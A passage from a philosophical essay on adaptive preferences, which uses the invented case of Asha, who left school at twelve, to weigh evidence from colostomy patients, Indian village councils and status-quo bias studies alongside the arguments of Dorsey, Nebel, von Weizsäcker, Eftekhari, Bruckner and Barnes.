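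These sums also assume that the two selves use the scale in the same way. Perhaps the studying Asha just gives higher ratings to whatever she is doing. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, describe a way to check. People with diabetes or emphysema rated life with their condition higher than healthy people did, so researchers had both groups rate 26 other circumstances, including dandruff, a long commute and an unpleasant boss. The groups used the scale in much the same way. We could in principle give both Ashas a similar list, as long as it contained enough things that she would see the same way in either life.

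Averaging is a reasonable way to be fair to several selves, but it doesn't show which of them adapted. If we give the home-formed Asha less weight because deprivation shaped her, we have already decided how far to discount her preferences, without the help we hoped full experience would give.

### Patients who have lived both ways

Nobody can run an experiment in which people live whole lives in different orders, but some patients live with a serious condition for a while and then recover, so they know both states at first hand. One example is a colostomy, a surgical opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. Some colostomies are permanent, while others are later reversed by surgeons.

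Loewenstein and Ubel report that they and their colleagues asked people with colostomies to make a *time trade-off*. The patients imagined that they had ten years to live, and said how much of that time they would give up to spend the rest with normal bowels. The median answer was 18 months, which means the median patient valued ten years with a colostomy about as much as eight and a half without one, or 0.85 on a scale where normal health is 1. Yet these patients reported moods much like other people's.

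That finding complicates the usual picture of adaptation. The patients' moods had almost completely adjusted, but many of them would still have given up a great deal to be rid of the colostomy. Loewenstein and Ubel think people care about what they are able to do, and about other things that a record of their moods leaves out. It would be a mistake to infer from these patients' cheerfulness that they had stopped wanting normal health, and an observer could make the same mistake about Jayamma.

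In *Misremembering Colostomies?* (2006), Dylan Smith, Peter Ubel and colleagues compared how current patients, former patients whose colostomies had been reversed, and members of the public valued life with a colostomy. Current patients gave it the highest value. Former patients rated it about as low as the public did.

Ignorance of what a colostomy is like could explain why the public disagreed with current patients, but it doesn't fully explain why former patients, who had lived with one, disagreed with them too. Most current patients also remember life before the operation, so both groups of patients had known both states. Each group was more favourable to the state it was in, as the invented ratings would predict.

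This evidence is only suggestive, because the patients weren't assigned to their groups at random. Temporary and permanent colostomies often treat different illnesses, and people with temporary ones have less time to get used to them. Those who disliked their colostomy most may also have been keenest to have it reversed. The article's title raises another possibility, that former patients misremember how they felt, which an idealised person with a perfect memory wouldn't do. So the study gives us a good reason not to treat someone as an authority merely because she has tried both options, but it can't show whether perfectly remembered experience would lead the two groups to agree.

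Loewenstein and Ubel also report an experiment that separates beliefs about how a condition would feel from the desire to avoid it. They asked people to recall good and bad events in their lives and how their feelings about these had changed over time. After this exercise, people expected life with paraplegia or an amputated leg to be better than they had before, which made their expectations more accurate. But in a further study, the exercise made no significant difference to how much life people would give up, or how great a risk of death they would accept, to avoid paraplegia, a colostomy, an amputation or chronic pain. The exercise was far from first-hand experience, so this is evidence about reflection and reports, not about living with the condition.

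### Villages with women in charge

The second body of evidence, from India, is much closer to Asha's situation. A constitutional amendment of 1993 reserved a third of the leadership positions on village councils for women. In West Bengal, officials chose the councils for reservation at random, so later differences between reserved and unreserved villages are probably effects of the policy. Lori Beaman, Esther Duflo, Rohini Pande and colleagues (2012), in *Female Leadership Raises Aspirations and Educational Attainment for Girls*, used 8,453 surveys of adolescents aged 11 to 15 and their parents in 495 villages. The researchers asked, among other things, how far the children should go in school, when they should marry and what work they should do.

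In villages that had never reserved the leadership position for a woman, parents had higher ambitions for boys than for girls, and adolescent boys had higher ambitions for themselves than girls did. Where the position had been reserved for a woman for two election cycles, the gap was 25 per cent smaller among parents and 32 per cent smaller among adolescents. The gap between girls and boys in educational attainment had disappeared, and girls spent less time on household chores. The researchers found no sign that young women's job prospects had changed, so they thought the women leaders had probably served mainly as role models.

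Random assignment makes this stronger evidence about causes than the colostomy study. It suggests that girls' hopes depend partly on what they see around them and can shift within ten years. It also suggests that such shifts don't require anything like full experience, since none of these girls had lived a leader's life, and watching someone else live it seems to have been enough to change what some of them hoped for. A test that counted only first-hand knowledge would miss this simple and apparently effective way to loosen an adapted preference.

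But the study can't show that the new aspirations had more authority than the old ones. An opponent of the policy could say that women leaders had shaped the wants of girls in the reserved villages just as custom had shaped those of other girls. Defenders could fairly reply that the girls in the reserved villages had seen an additional option without losing sight of any. It is also unclear how much the girls' rankings changed, if at all. Some may have wanted to stay at school all along and only now thought it worth saying so, while others may have come to want a longer education because it had begun to look likely.

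The adolescents in the survey were close in age to Asha's daughter, and the parents answered for their children. Nobody reported whether the mothers had begun to want anything different for themselves. After ten years with a woman leading the council, even the second Asha might decide that her daughter should stay at school, while still preferring the kitchen to a classroom for herself.

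## Whether coherent preferences can still favour the status quo

Coherence can count against the first Asha's preference for housework because she also admires learning. The second Asha's other attitudes all support her preference. If the lack of schooling helped to shape them all, they are all adaptive and support one another.

Asking Asha whether she endorses her preference adds little, because she would answer from the same values. Wittgenstein described someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that the news in it is true. If Asha takes pride in her house and has a low opinion of study only because girls left school at twelve, these are not two independent reasons for her preference, and their agreement supports it less than it seems to.

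A subjectivist can resist the comparison with newspapers. Extra copies of a paper are poor evidence of what happened yesterday because they all rely on the same reporter, and what happened doesn't depend on what the paper printed. On a subjectivist theory, Asha's values make things good for her rather than providing evidence of a good that was already there, so they needn't have independent origins. This is a fair reply, but it means the subjectivist must also accept that agreement among her values shows only that they are settled, not that they are sound.

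Coherence is most useful for judging small changes. When a cafeteria moves the cake to the front, Joe may start choosing it, but he cares about his health as much as before, so we can judge the new choice by that. A larger change leaves fewer unchanged attitudes to judge by. If a town closes its centre to cars, residents who opposed the plan may come to enjoy walking, mind slow journeys less and value quiet more. Their approval fits their new attitudes, just as their opposition fitted their old ones. A childhood without school is also a large change of this kind.

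### Whether the values have become her own

The best reply on the second Asha's behalf is that her values have become her own, however they began. She has lived by them for twenty years and is bringing up a child by them. She has no truer self beneath them, so an adviser who set them all aside would no longer be advising her.

We can test this reply with a case that leaves out the twenty years. Suppose a young woman is about to start training as a nurse, and overnight a hypnotist gives her the second Asha's whole outlook. In the morning her values fit together as well as Asha's do, but it would be strange to say that missing the training was already no loss to her. So coherence isn't enough to give values authority.

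A defender will say that Asha has lived by her values, whereas the hypnotised woman hasn't lived by her new ones. Over the years Asha has gained a marriage, a good deal of skill, neighbours who rely on her, and a house that is largely her own work. These are strong reasons not to upset her values today, much like the reasons for leaving the widow's fast alone. But they would be just as strong even if staying at school would have given her a better life.

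The reply also has an awkward consequence for girls who minded leaving school. Suppose a girl cried for months when her schooling ended, then slowly came to share her mother's view of it. If integrated values determine what is good for her, being kept at home was bad for her at first but stopped being bad once she had adapted completely. This implies that a village can shorten girls' loss by changing their values more thoroughly. Some subjectivists will accept this, but it is the result that first made Elster suspicious of wants.

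Still, Asha has lived by this preference for twenty years, which is a good reason to think it is her own and a reason for other people to defer to her. It doesn't show that her life at home is better for her than a life of study would have been.

### Dorsey's principle of Independence

In "Preferences, Welfare, and the Status-Quo Bias" (2010), Dale Dorsey argues that people come to prefer what they will probably get, and that this tendency distorts commonly accepted theories of well-being. He appeals to a principle called Independence. As Nebel reports it in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015), whether one thing would be better for a person than another at a given time does not depend on which is more likely to occur.

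The principle is attractive in simple cases. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that her chance of walking again is 20 per cent, not 70 per cent as he had thought. She now has reason to change her plans, perhaps by looking at ground-floor flats. But the new figure doesn't make walking any less good for her.

Dorsey's own example is Erin, who at first prefers the life of a great dancer to the life of a great painter. She trains as a dancer for years but is almost always rejected. She then decides to become a painter and, to avoid further frustration and regret, changes her preferences so that she now prefers the life of a great painter. Dorsey denies that this preference has authority over her well-being, meaning that having it isn't enough to make the painter's life better for her.

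Erin is a useful case because she passes most of the other tests. She changed her preferences knowingly, so Elster would call the change character planning, and nothing about it has to stay hidden from her. It need not have involved any injustice. An objectivist has no obvious complaint either, since a life of painting doesn't seem worse than a life of dancing.

Full experience and coherence don't clearly help. An informed Erin would know what it is like to dance before a full house, but she would also know how poor her chances were. If her wants tend to follow her chances, better information about those chances may only make her wants follow them more closely. She could make her new preference for painting coherent by making friends with painters and deciding that dance is a shallow art. Had she failed at painting first, she might have formed an equally coherent preference for dancing. A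 theory that relies on what the informed and coherent Erin prefers would then give opposite verdicts on the same two lives, depending on which she thought she could have.

Dorsey proposes a different way of characterising a person's preferences, meant to avoid the bias, rather than concluding that preferences are irrelevant to well-being. He later came to doubt that adaptation itself was the problem. Any proposal of this kind has to rely on something in the person that her opportunities haven't altered. Erin may have plenty that qualifies, such as her love of movement or the reasons she once gave for admiring dancers. It is much less clear what would qualify in someone who has only ever wanted the life she was going to get.

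Independence is also harder to interpret than the case of the patient suggests. Suppose a girl in the mountains takes up skiing because there is snow outside, a girl on the coast takes up sailing, and each comes to love her sport. If Independence means that likelihood may not affect what is good for them even by shaping what they love, most ordinary tastes lose their authority. If it means only that being likely isn't itself a merit, the skier's preference can still count. But so can Erin's preference for painting, since she now prefers it for its own sake, so Dorsey's verdict on her requires a stronger reading of Independence.

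An intermediate reading would distrust preferences that people formed in response to what was open to them, and accept those they formed through experience of the thing they prefer. It would accept the skier's love of her sport and the love of music in a girl brought up by musicians. On this reading, the second Asha's liking for running a house is sound, because it comes from years of running one. Her low regard for study is doubtful, because she formed it in response to study never being a likely part of her life, and she has had almost no contact with it since she was twelve.

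### What likelihood does to people's ratings

The psychological part of Dorsey's argument has some experimental support. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, surveyed 288 Democrats, Republicans and nonpartisans just before the 2000 American presidential election. They varied how likely it seemed that George W. Bush or Al Gore would win, and asked how desirable each result would be. Supporters of both parties rated each candidate, including the one they opposed, as more desirable the more likely he seemed to win.

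Kay and colleagues found that only people who were motivationally involved in the outcome rated it as more desirable when it seemed more likely. This fits the idea that they were protecting themselves from disappointment. If people had simply inferred that a winning candidate must have some merit, those with no party should have done the same, perhaps more readily, since they had fewer fixed opinions.

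But these results are about ratings, and an option's rating can rise without changing its rank. A Democrat who expected Bush to win may have thought a little better of him while still much preferring Gore. The survey also included nobody who had spent twenty years getting used to the result. The experiment supports the claim that how likely an outcome seems affects how people evaluate it, but it can't show how often this effect is strong enough to reverse a preference for a whole way of life.

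*Inaugurating Rationalization* describes three field studies, of a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a smoking ban in Ontario and Donald Trump's presidency. People rationalised each of these more once it took effect than they had while they were only expecting it. People don't always respond to restrictions in this way, since being denied something can also make them want it more. But where they do adjust, they seem to adjust to what is actual as well as to what is probable.

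Economists have mostly studied choices. The best-known experiments are William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser's from 1988, summarised in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991). In one, people imagined inheriting money from a great-uncle and choosing among four investments: shares in a moderate-risk company, shares in a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. Some read that the inheritance was in cash, and others that much of it was already in one of the four investments and could be moved with almost no taxes or fees. People were significantly more likely to choose an investment if they had inherited it.

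The great-uncle might have known what he was doing, so keeping his investments isn't obviously silly. Kahneman and colleagues also describe a survey of Californian electricity customers that is closer to Asha's situation. One group had a much more reliable supply than the other. The company asked both groups to rank six combinations of reliability and price, including the one each group already had.

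| | Ranked their own service first | Ranked the other group's service first |
|---|---|---|
| Customers with reliable supply | 60.2 per cent | 5.7 per cent, though it would have been 30 per cent cheaper |
| Customers with unreliable supply | 58.3 per cent | 5.8 per cent, at a price 30 per cent higher |

The two groups had similar incomes and used similar amounts of electricity. Their answers look like Asha's ratings on a larger scale, with each group favouring what it was used to. But some customers may have had practical reasons for staying as they were. Someone used to power cuts may already own a good stove and a box of candles, and so have less to gain from a better supply.

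People who stick with what they have also may not *like* it more. Gal, in *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, argues that people need a motive to change, and that their preferences are often too vague to supply one. On this explanation, someone who keeps the municipal bonds may have no opinion about bonds. More experience might end this sort of inertia by giving her a definite preference, but it wouldn't have the same effect on the second Asha, whose preference is already quite definite.

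### Whether subjectivists can object to the bias

Nebel defines status-quo bias as a tendency to prefer a state of affairs because it is the status quo. A good sign of it is that the person would lose the preference if she learned that something else was the status quo. His definition doesn't require the bias to be irrational, and he argues that on a subjective theory there is no plausible way to show that it is.

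Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the Reversal Test to detect irrational cases. If someone opposes a change in one direction, we ask whether they also oppose a change in the other. Suppose the second Asha doesn't want girls to leave school later than twelve, but doesn't want them to leave at ten either. If she is right about both, twelve must be about the best age, and it would be quite a coincidence if the village had arrived at it by accident. She may have a good explanation, such as that girls of twelve can read a letter and are old enough to be useful at home. If she has none, we may suspect that she favours twelve because she is used to it.

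The test only shifts the burden of explanation. We still need to know what would be wrong with favouring twelve for that reason, and a subjectivist can't answer by saying that the age has no merit apart from people's attitudes to it.

A subjectivist might say that a fully informed person would lose the bias. Nebel replies that in many experiments nobody lacks any relevant information. The heirs can read about all four investments, whichever one the great-uncle chose. The subjectivist could instead stipulate that the idealised person doesn't know what the status quo is. That would remove the bias, but Nebel objects that it assumes that the status quo is irrelevant, which the subjectivist was supposed to show.

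Sobel's ice-cream test suggests a less arbitrary defence of the stipulation. His testers hide which flavour they expect to win because they want to know how people respond to the ice cream. We might hide from Asha which life she is going to lead for the same reason, since her chances of leading a life aren't part of what that life is like. This seems to answer the charge that subjectivists are just adding the status quo to a list of forbidden influences. But hiding this information only removes a bias that operates while she is judging. The second Asha would still think books are dull even if she forgot which life awaited her.

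Subjectivists might also call the bias arbitrary. Michael Smith's demand for unified desires suggests this objection, as does Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays. The man would choose hours of agony next Tuesday over five minutes of slight pain on any other day. Parfit thinks the man's indifference is arbitrary because nothing about Tuesdays counts in favour of it. Subjectivists can't use that explanation, since they don't think facts about the things themselves give us reasons to prefer them.

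Nebel considers whether "arbitrary" could mean that a preference relies on an artificial distinction, one that marks no real difference in the world. This definition doesn't cover every case. Negative charge is a real physical property, but a woman whose greatest aim is to count negatively charged particles still seems to have an arbitrary aim. The definition also doesn't rule out a preference for the status quo, because "what exists now" is no more artificial than "what happens to me", and it isn't irrational to care about what happens to oneself.

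Nebel finally considers whether a subjectivist could appeal to how a practice began. A genie offers the British Parliament a free switch to driving on the right. The signs would reverse, and drivers would wake with vivid memories of always having driven on the right. Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to prefer the left merely because it is the status quo. A subjectivist could explain this by saying that the original choice was essentially random. But if left-handed legislators had chosen the left out of superstition, they would have had a motive for the rule, and Parliament would still have no reason to keep it. Nebel concludes that Parliament lacks a reason because nothing about driving on the left is good for its own sake.

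This argument is persuasive about rationality, but Dorsey's claim was about authority. Nebel says it isn't clear that Dorsey thinks the bias irrational. Erin may have been sensible to adapt, and may be making no mistake in preferring to paint, even if her preference doesn't make painting better for her. A subjectivist who accepts Independence could therefore agree with most of what Nebel says.

Nebel has two further objections to Independence itself. One is that it excludes good reasons for keeping things as they are. For example, changing to the metric system might be worse for the United States than keeping its customary measures, because the change would be expensive. That expense depends on which system Americans now use, but not on which they are likely to use. The change would cost just as much if Congress had already voted for it and it were certain to happen. As worded, Independence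 therefore seems to survive this objection, though Nebel doubts that a narrower version could still condemn status-quo bias.

Nebel's other objection comes from the fit requirement. He loves philosophy and has little athletic ambition. In judging whether he would be better off as a great basketball player than as a decent philosopher, he thinks he can legitimately start from the attitudes he has, because a judge who ignored them would be judging for somebody else. How much this counts against Dorsey depends on how we read Independence. The weak reading doesn't require us to ignore his love of philosophy, but the strong reading requires us to discount it to the extent that he loves philosophy because he was likely to do it, which makes the objection a good one.

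Nebel thinks objectivists can say more in favour of the bias. He draws on G. A. Cohen, who held that we have reason to preserve existing valuable things even when we could replace them with something equally good or better. In the Book of Job, God lets Satan destroy Job's family, and Job later has ten more children. Nobody thinks the new children make up for the ones who died. Similarly, if Erin discovers that she could succeed as a dancer after all, she has some reason, though perhaps a weak one, to keep her life as a painter.

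Cohen's principle protects only what is valuable, so it doesn't support a wife's preference for her husband's domination. Nebel thinks her preference is irrational because of what domination is like. The principle would support the second Asha if her household is a good one, which it may well be. But it protects things that already exist. When she was twelve, she had no household to preserve, so the principle can't explain why leaving school was better for her than staying.

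### Improvements that never lead back

Economists like to judge policies by people's preferences, but if a policy also changes those preferences, this is like measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker argues that preferences can still be a useful measure if we know how they change.

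He uses "adaptive preferences" to mean, roughly, that people value their present situation more highly, compared with the alternatives, than they would if they were in a different one. This sense is his own and doesn't involve a lack of alternatives. He also calls it preference conservatism, the name used here to avoid confusion. He supposes that a person who lives with an option *x* for long enough develops settled preferences, her *x*-preferences. Her preferences are conservative if, whenever she prefers *y* to *x* by her *x*-preferences, she also prefers *y* to *x* by her *y*-preferences. For example, if someone with conservative preferences lives in Berlin and would rather live in Paris, she will still prefer Paris once she has settled there.

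Asha's ratings satisfy this definition, since neither life makes her want the other. Bykvist's man violates it, because he will wish he were single if he marries and married if he doesn't. He could go back and forth for ever and regard every move as an improvement.

An improvement sequence is a series of changes, each of which the person prefers according to the preferences she formed in the situation she is leaving. Asha can't get from home to study in one such step, because at home she rates study at 5 and home at 8. But von Weizsäcker asks whether she could get there gradually. Suppose the first Asha could also stay at home and take an evening class, and her ratings are as follows.

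| | Home only | Home with an evening class | Full-time study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by preferences formed at home | 8 | 8.4 | 5 |
| Judged by preferences formed with the class | 7 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| Judged by preferences formed in study | 3 | 6 | 9 |

She prefers taking the evening class to staying at home without it, so she joins. After a year or two, her preferences have changed, and she slightly prefers full-time study to the class. Once she is a full-time student, she prefers that to either alternative. Each step was an improvement by her preferences at the time, and no series of improvements would lead her back to staying at home. Von Weizsäcker suggests that in such a case we can treat full-time study as superior, in a certain sense, even though she would have refused it at the start.

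This works only if no improvement sequence leads back to its starting point. Otherwise we could show that study was superior to home and also that home was superior to study. His first theorem is that no sequence does this if preferences are conservative and satisfy some further conditions.

The general proof is long, but von Weizsäcker gives a short one for cases where we can put numbers on how good each option is for someone with given preferences. Assume that an option gets its highest rating from the preferences it produces, so that people are happiest with a situation once they have got used to it. The table satisfies this, because the highest number in each column is the one from the matching row. As Asha moves from home to the class and then to study, her ratings go

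8 < 8.4 ≤ 8.6 < 8.8 ≤ 9.

The rating rises at each step because she prefers the new option, and it doesn't fall while she gets used to it, so it can never return to the 8 she started from. This version assumes that we can compare ratings across her changing preferences. The general version doesn't need that assumption because it uses only her rankings.

Without the further conditions, conservative preferences can lead someone in a circle. Suppose that a woman's only options are home, shop work and study. Living at home makes her rank the shop first, home second and study third. Working in the shop makes her rank study first, the shop second and home third. Studying makes her rank home first, study second and the shop third. Her preferences are conservative, because she would still approve of each change she wants after making it. But she goes from home to the shop, from the shop to study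 and from study back to home, preferring each new option to the one she leaves.

Von Weizsäcker excludes this by assuming, among other things, that preferences vary continuously and that more of everything is always better. These assumptions are natural for baskets of goods, since people can buy slightly more bread and less cheese. They are less natural for ways of life, which often can't be changed in small steps. Although Asha can vary her hours of study, being a mother of three is not a matter of degree.

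His second theorem goes in the other direction. If improvement sequences never lead back to where they started, and a person with a given budget always ends up buying the same things whatever she liked to begin with, then we can give every basket a number that doesn't depend on her current preferences. One basket has a higher number than another if and only if an improvement sequence leads from the second to the first. These numbers would provide a standard that stays fixed while preferences change, which adaptation seemed to rule out.

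Even so, the standard may not measure what is good for someone. A man who enjoys a glass of wine on Saturdays might come to want one every evening, and then, once used to that, three. At each stage he prefers the next step, and he never wants to go back. The theory would rank three glasses a night above one on Saturdays. Von Weizsäcker assumes that people will choose a path of improvements over staying put, even though they know it will change their preferences, provided they don't expect it to lead back to where they began. But many people who drink one glass a week would decline a path that they knew led to three a night.

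The second Asha thinks study is dull, so she might rate the evening class at only 6. No step away from home is then an improvement for her, and if she had grown up as a scholar, no step away from study would be one either. Where she ends up depends on where she starts, which the second theorem assumes never happens. Von Weizsäcker recognises such cases but leaves them for later work, remarking that people in them will probably settle for something better than anything nearby but not the best available.

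## Whether adaptation is itself the fault

When Dorsey wrote about Erin, the dancer who taught herself to prefer painting, he thought her preference lost its authority because she had adapted it to what was likely. Seven years later, in "Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring" (2017), he accepted that some adaptive preferences are troubling but denied that adaptation explains why. If he is right, showing that an idealised Asha's preferences are still influenced by her upbringing is not a strong objection to them, because that influence may be harmless.

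### Dorsey's two tests

People often take the fact that a preference is adaptive as a reason to distrust it. Dorsey asks what could justify this and sets two tests for an answer. It must explain why a lack of alternatives matters more than the other accidents that shape what people want. It must also make adaptation itself a reason for suspicion, rather than some other feature that only some adaptive preferences have.

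The first test is harder than it sounds. Suppose a woman loves the trombone because her father played one at home, and her friend loves it because it was the only instrument left in the school cupboard. Only the friend's preference is adaptive, but neither woman chose the cause of her preference, and it isn't obvious why a lack of other instruments should be a worse cause than a father's playing.

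Dorsey thinks the usual explanations of why adaptive preferences are troubling fail. An objectivist might say that they are for bad things, such as a life with too little food. But going hungry is just as bad for a woman who does it because thinness is in fashion as for one who grew up in poverty. Once we know that something is bad for a person, learning that she adapted to it doesn't help explain what is troubling about her preference. Plenty of adaptive preferences are also for good things, such as playing the trombone.

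Explanations that appeal to autonomy face a dilemma. If a preference isn't autonomous because its holder didn't choose its cause, the musician's daughter is in the same position as her friend. If the problem is more specific, such as Colburn's hidden influences, we should look for hidden influences rather than adaptation, since some adaptive preferences don't involve them and some preferences do even when the person had every alternative.

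Dorsey himself proposed the explanation from status-quo bias, and it does little better on these tests. A grocer's son may come to want the shop because everyone has always assumed that he will take it over, even though he could easily do something else. His preference is shaped by what is likely, but not by a lack of alternatives. So if the fault is letting likelihood shape one's preferences, restricted options are only one of its causes. And if we condemn every preference that likelihood helped to shape, we also have to condemn that of the skier who grew up among mountains.

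Anyone who thinks adaptation is always bad has to explain why some cases seem so innocent, and calling its badness a brute fact doesn't explain this. For example, a man who learns that he has diabetes might have to give up most sweet things and, after a few months, no longer want them. His preference has adapted to a restriction, but hardly anyone would think it suspect.

Khader counts a preference as adaptive only if it is harmful and bad conditions produced it. This excludes the diabetic, whose new preference is good for him. But the two hungry women are still a problem, because they harm themselves equally and only the one who grew up poor has an adaptive preference. Khader has a good practical reason to separate them, since a development worker could help the poor woman by improving her circumstances. But that reason only supports treating the women differently, and doesn't show that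 adaptation makes either preference worse.

### Evidence of a fault

A defender of the common suspicion could make the weaker claim that adaptation is evidence of a fault, not the fault itself. Doctors similarly treat a fever as a sign of infection, even though many fevers have other causes.

Suppose, for example, that in a town where girls stay at school until eighteen, 100 women say they prefer household work to study, and 90 of them would still say so after a year of adult classes. In Asha's village, where girls leave school at twelve, only 60 of 100 women who say the same would still say so after the classes. The chance that a woman's preference would change with experience is then 40 per cent in the village, compared with 10 per cent in the town. That is a good reason to ask a woman from the village some questions before relying on what she says.

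But if she has already taken the classes and kept her preference, her village no longer gives us a reason to think that experience would change it, because we can now look at her experience directly. We should expect this if adaptation is a sign of the trouble rather than the trouble itself.

The evidential view also partly passes Dorsey's first test. If the musician's daughter has other instruments to try, she can discover that she would rather play the cello, whereas her friend can't. So a mistake is likely to last longer when someone lacks alternatives.

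The strength of the evidence depends on which options were missing and why. Children whose parents keep no sweets in the house may grow up preferring fruit, and the restriction is some evidence that their preference is good for them. Poverty and custom rarely restrict people's options in ways that benefit them. So we learn much more from knowing that a preference formed among girls who had to leave school than from knowing only that it is adaptive. Dorsey could accept all of this, because it concerns when to look for a fault and leaves open what the fault is.

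### A mistake in the fox's reasoning

In *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, Eftekhari (2021) answers Dorsey more directly by trying to identify a mistake peculiar to adaptation. Eftekhari agrees that only some adaptive preferences are problematic. In the problematic ones, a person changes the content of the reasons behind her preference because an option has become unavailable.

The account draws on Donald Davidson's work on practical reasoning and on Luc Bovens's use of it to explain sour grapes. A person compares her options by various criteria, then reaches an overall judgement about what to do. In Eftekhari's example, someone choosing between two cars gives fuel efficiency more weight than an elegant interior because she has a long drive to work. Then she finds that she can't buy the efficient car. This gives her a good reason to buy the other one, but no reason to think that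 the first car used more petrol than she had supposed, or that petrol matters less, because her drive is as long as before.

The fox would make no mistake if he simply gave up on the grapes. Eftekhari compares him to a dieter who turns down a dessert. Every criterion that concerns the dessert favours eating it, but her overall judgement also takes into account her plans and her view of herself as a disciplined person. She needn't pretend that the dessert is stale. Similarly, the fox could treat the height of the trellis as a reason not to pursue the grapes and still believe that they are sweet. His mistake is to treat the height as if it affected the taste.

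Eftekhari doesn't say how much it should matter to people that something is out of reach. Some may keep pursuing it because giving up would betray their most cherished values.

This seems right about the fox, but the mistake is probably not peculiar to adaptation. Suppose a man who has paid for the elegant car now tells himself that nobody really needs to save petrol. He could have chosen either car, but he has let an irrelevant fact, that he has already paid, change his view of what matters. Dorsey could say that the fault is judging a thing by facts that have no bearing on it, and that being unable to get it is only one such fact.

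Eftekhari's account also applies only if the person had an earlier judgement to distort. The fox has one, and so might the girl who cried when her schooling ended and later decided that books were dull. The second Asha may never have thought well of study, so she may not have revised any judgement. If she dislikes books because of what the older women told her, she may have been credulous, but she hasn't reasoned from "I can't have this" to "it's no good". Erin reasons correctly as long as she takes up painting because she can't succeed as a dancer, and doesn't persuade herself that dancing is a lesser art.

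### When adapting makes sense

Bruckner defends a much larger group of adaptive preferences. His *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) covers preferences that people first form in response to their options, as well as existing preferences that they change in response to them. His defence therefore applies to someone who never wanted anything else, which may be true of the second Asha. He argues that many preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing.

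Bruckner counts an adaptive preference as rational if the person would endorse it on reflection, whether or not she ever reflects, and as irrational if she would not. For example, a keen sailor might take a job far from the sea and gradually come to prefer hill-walking. If he thought about it, he would probably be glad of the change, and it would be strange to tell him that his reasons for going out on Saturday are worse than a born hill-walker's. The fox, by contrast, would be embarrassed to realise that he calls the grapes sour because he can't reach them.

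The second Asha would pass this test as easily as she passes Frankfurt's. Bruckner's view therefore implies that it is rational for her to act on her preference, which seems correct. If she spends tomorrow on her house rather than a textbook, she makes no mistake by her own standards. But acting on one's preferences can be rational even if one would have been better off with different ones.

Rosa Terlazzo develops this point about well-being by considering experiences that transform people and leave them with adaptive preferences. What such a person now prefers can be better for her, as she now is, than what she would have preferred if things had gone differently. Yet a different transformation might have been better for the person she was before. Terlazzo argues that both claims hold on all the most widely defended accounts of well-being.

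The earlier ratings of Asha's two lives show how both can be true. Judged by the preferences she formed at home, life at home scores 8 and study scores 5, so home is now better for her. But when she was twelve, she could have left school and come to rate her life at 8, or stayed and come to rate it at 9. If those ratings are comparable, it would have been better for the girl to stay at school, even though it isn't better for the woman to go back. If the 8 and 9 were reversed, leaving school would have been better for her, although it would still have led to an adaptive preference.

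This explains why we might regret the village's rule without wanting to change Asha. It is also easier for subjectivists to accept, because they can accept her present preferences as they are and still say that the rule deprived her of something.

### Taking people at their word

Calling a preference adaptive can itself do harm, as Elizabeth Barnes has argued about disability. Barnes defends the *mere-difference view*, which holds that physical disabilities don't by themselves make people worse off overall, although the way others treat disabled people often does. Critics often attribute disabled people's reports of living well to adaptation.

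In *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009), Barnes argues that this reply proves too much, because most members of minorities live with restrictions that other people don't face. Suppose a gay man in a hostile society says that he wouldn't want to be straight. He has fewer options than his straight brother and has learned to live with that, but few people now would conclude that he is fooling himself. Someone who believes him but doubts the disabled person must already think that disability is worse in a way that being gay isn't. That view may be defensible, but defending it takes more than calling the disabled person's preference "adaptive".

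In a 2016 reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu, Barnes adds that what we can safely take for granted is different when we discuss a marginalised group like disabled people. A philosopher may find it obvious that blind people have worse lives because he has heard it all his life, mostly from people who can see. His confidence could be as much a product of his surroundings as blind people's contentment is of theirs.

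Whether others believe disabled people about their own well-being can matter a great deal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being*, the assumption that disabled people are badly off has contributed to doctors withholding life-saving treatment from disabled infants, and to health services valuing disabled lives less when setting priorities.

The colostomy patients show how this can happen. Their median answer was that ten years with a colostomy were worth about eight and a half healthy years. Suppose a health service decides that these patients have merely adapted, and uses the public's valuation instead, say seven years. An operation that gives a colostomy patient ten more years of life now counts as seven healthy years instead of eight and a half, so saving these patients' lives becomes a lower priority. Reversing their colostomies becomes a higher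 priority, because a reversal now gains three healthy years in every ten instead of one and a half.

A deaf woman who says that she values being deaf is the best authority on whether she does. But if she says that she is no worse off than she would have been with hearing, she is comparing her life with one she may never have led, and she could be mistaken even if nothing has distorted her view. A hearing person who says that he is better off than he would have been deaf is at least as badly placed to judge, so if adaptation is a reason for caution about her testimony, the same caution applies to his.

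In discussions of disability, people also tend to confuse what is good for someone with what society owes her. Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, therefore separates preferences that are a poor guide to someone's interests from preferences that are a poor guide to just policy. Begon thinks that all adaptive preferences fall short of autonomy, but that only those that mislead about well-being are irrational. Suppose a wheelchair user has arranged her life so that she never needs a bus, and doesn't care whether the buses have ramps. She may be right about what makes her life go well and still be entitled to a bus she can board. Begon argues that we can disregard her indifference when deciding what she is entitled to, without implying that she is irrational.

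Here a lack of alternatives does matter more than other accidents of upbringing. If she lost interest in buses because the council left out the ramps, the council can't defend its decision by pointing to her lack of interest. It would have a better defence if she had simply never liked buses. The council has to justify the restriction, and it can't use the restriction's own effects to do so. Elster's complaint about the fox had the same structure, and this argument seems the best answer to Dorsey's first test. But it is about justice, and it doesn't show that adapting makes her preference a worse guide to her own good.

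### The pilot and the pill

If adaptation isn't a fault, a person might do just as well by changing her desires to suit the world as by changing the world to suit them. Dorsey denies this in *A Theory of Prudence*, using the example of Faith, a distinguished Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut and has only one set of tests left to take. She could take the tests, or she could swallow a pill that would permanently change her values, so that she would rather be a pilot and stay on Earth.

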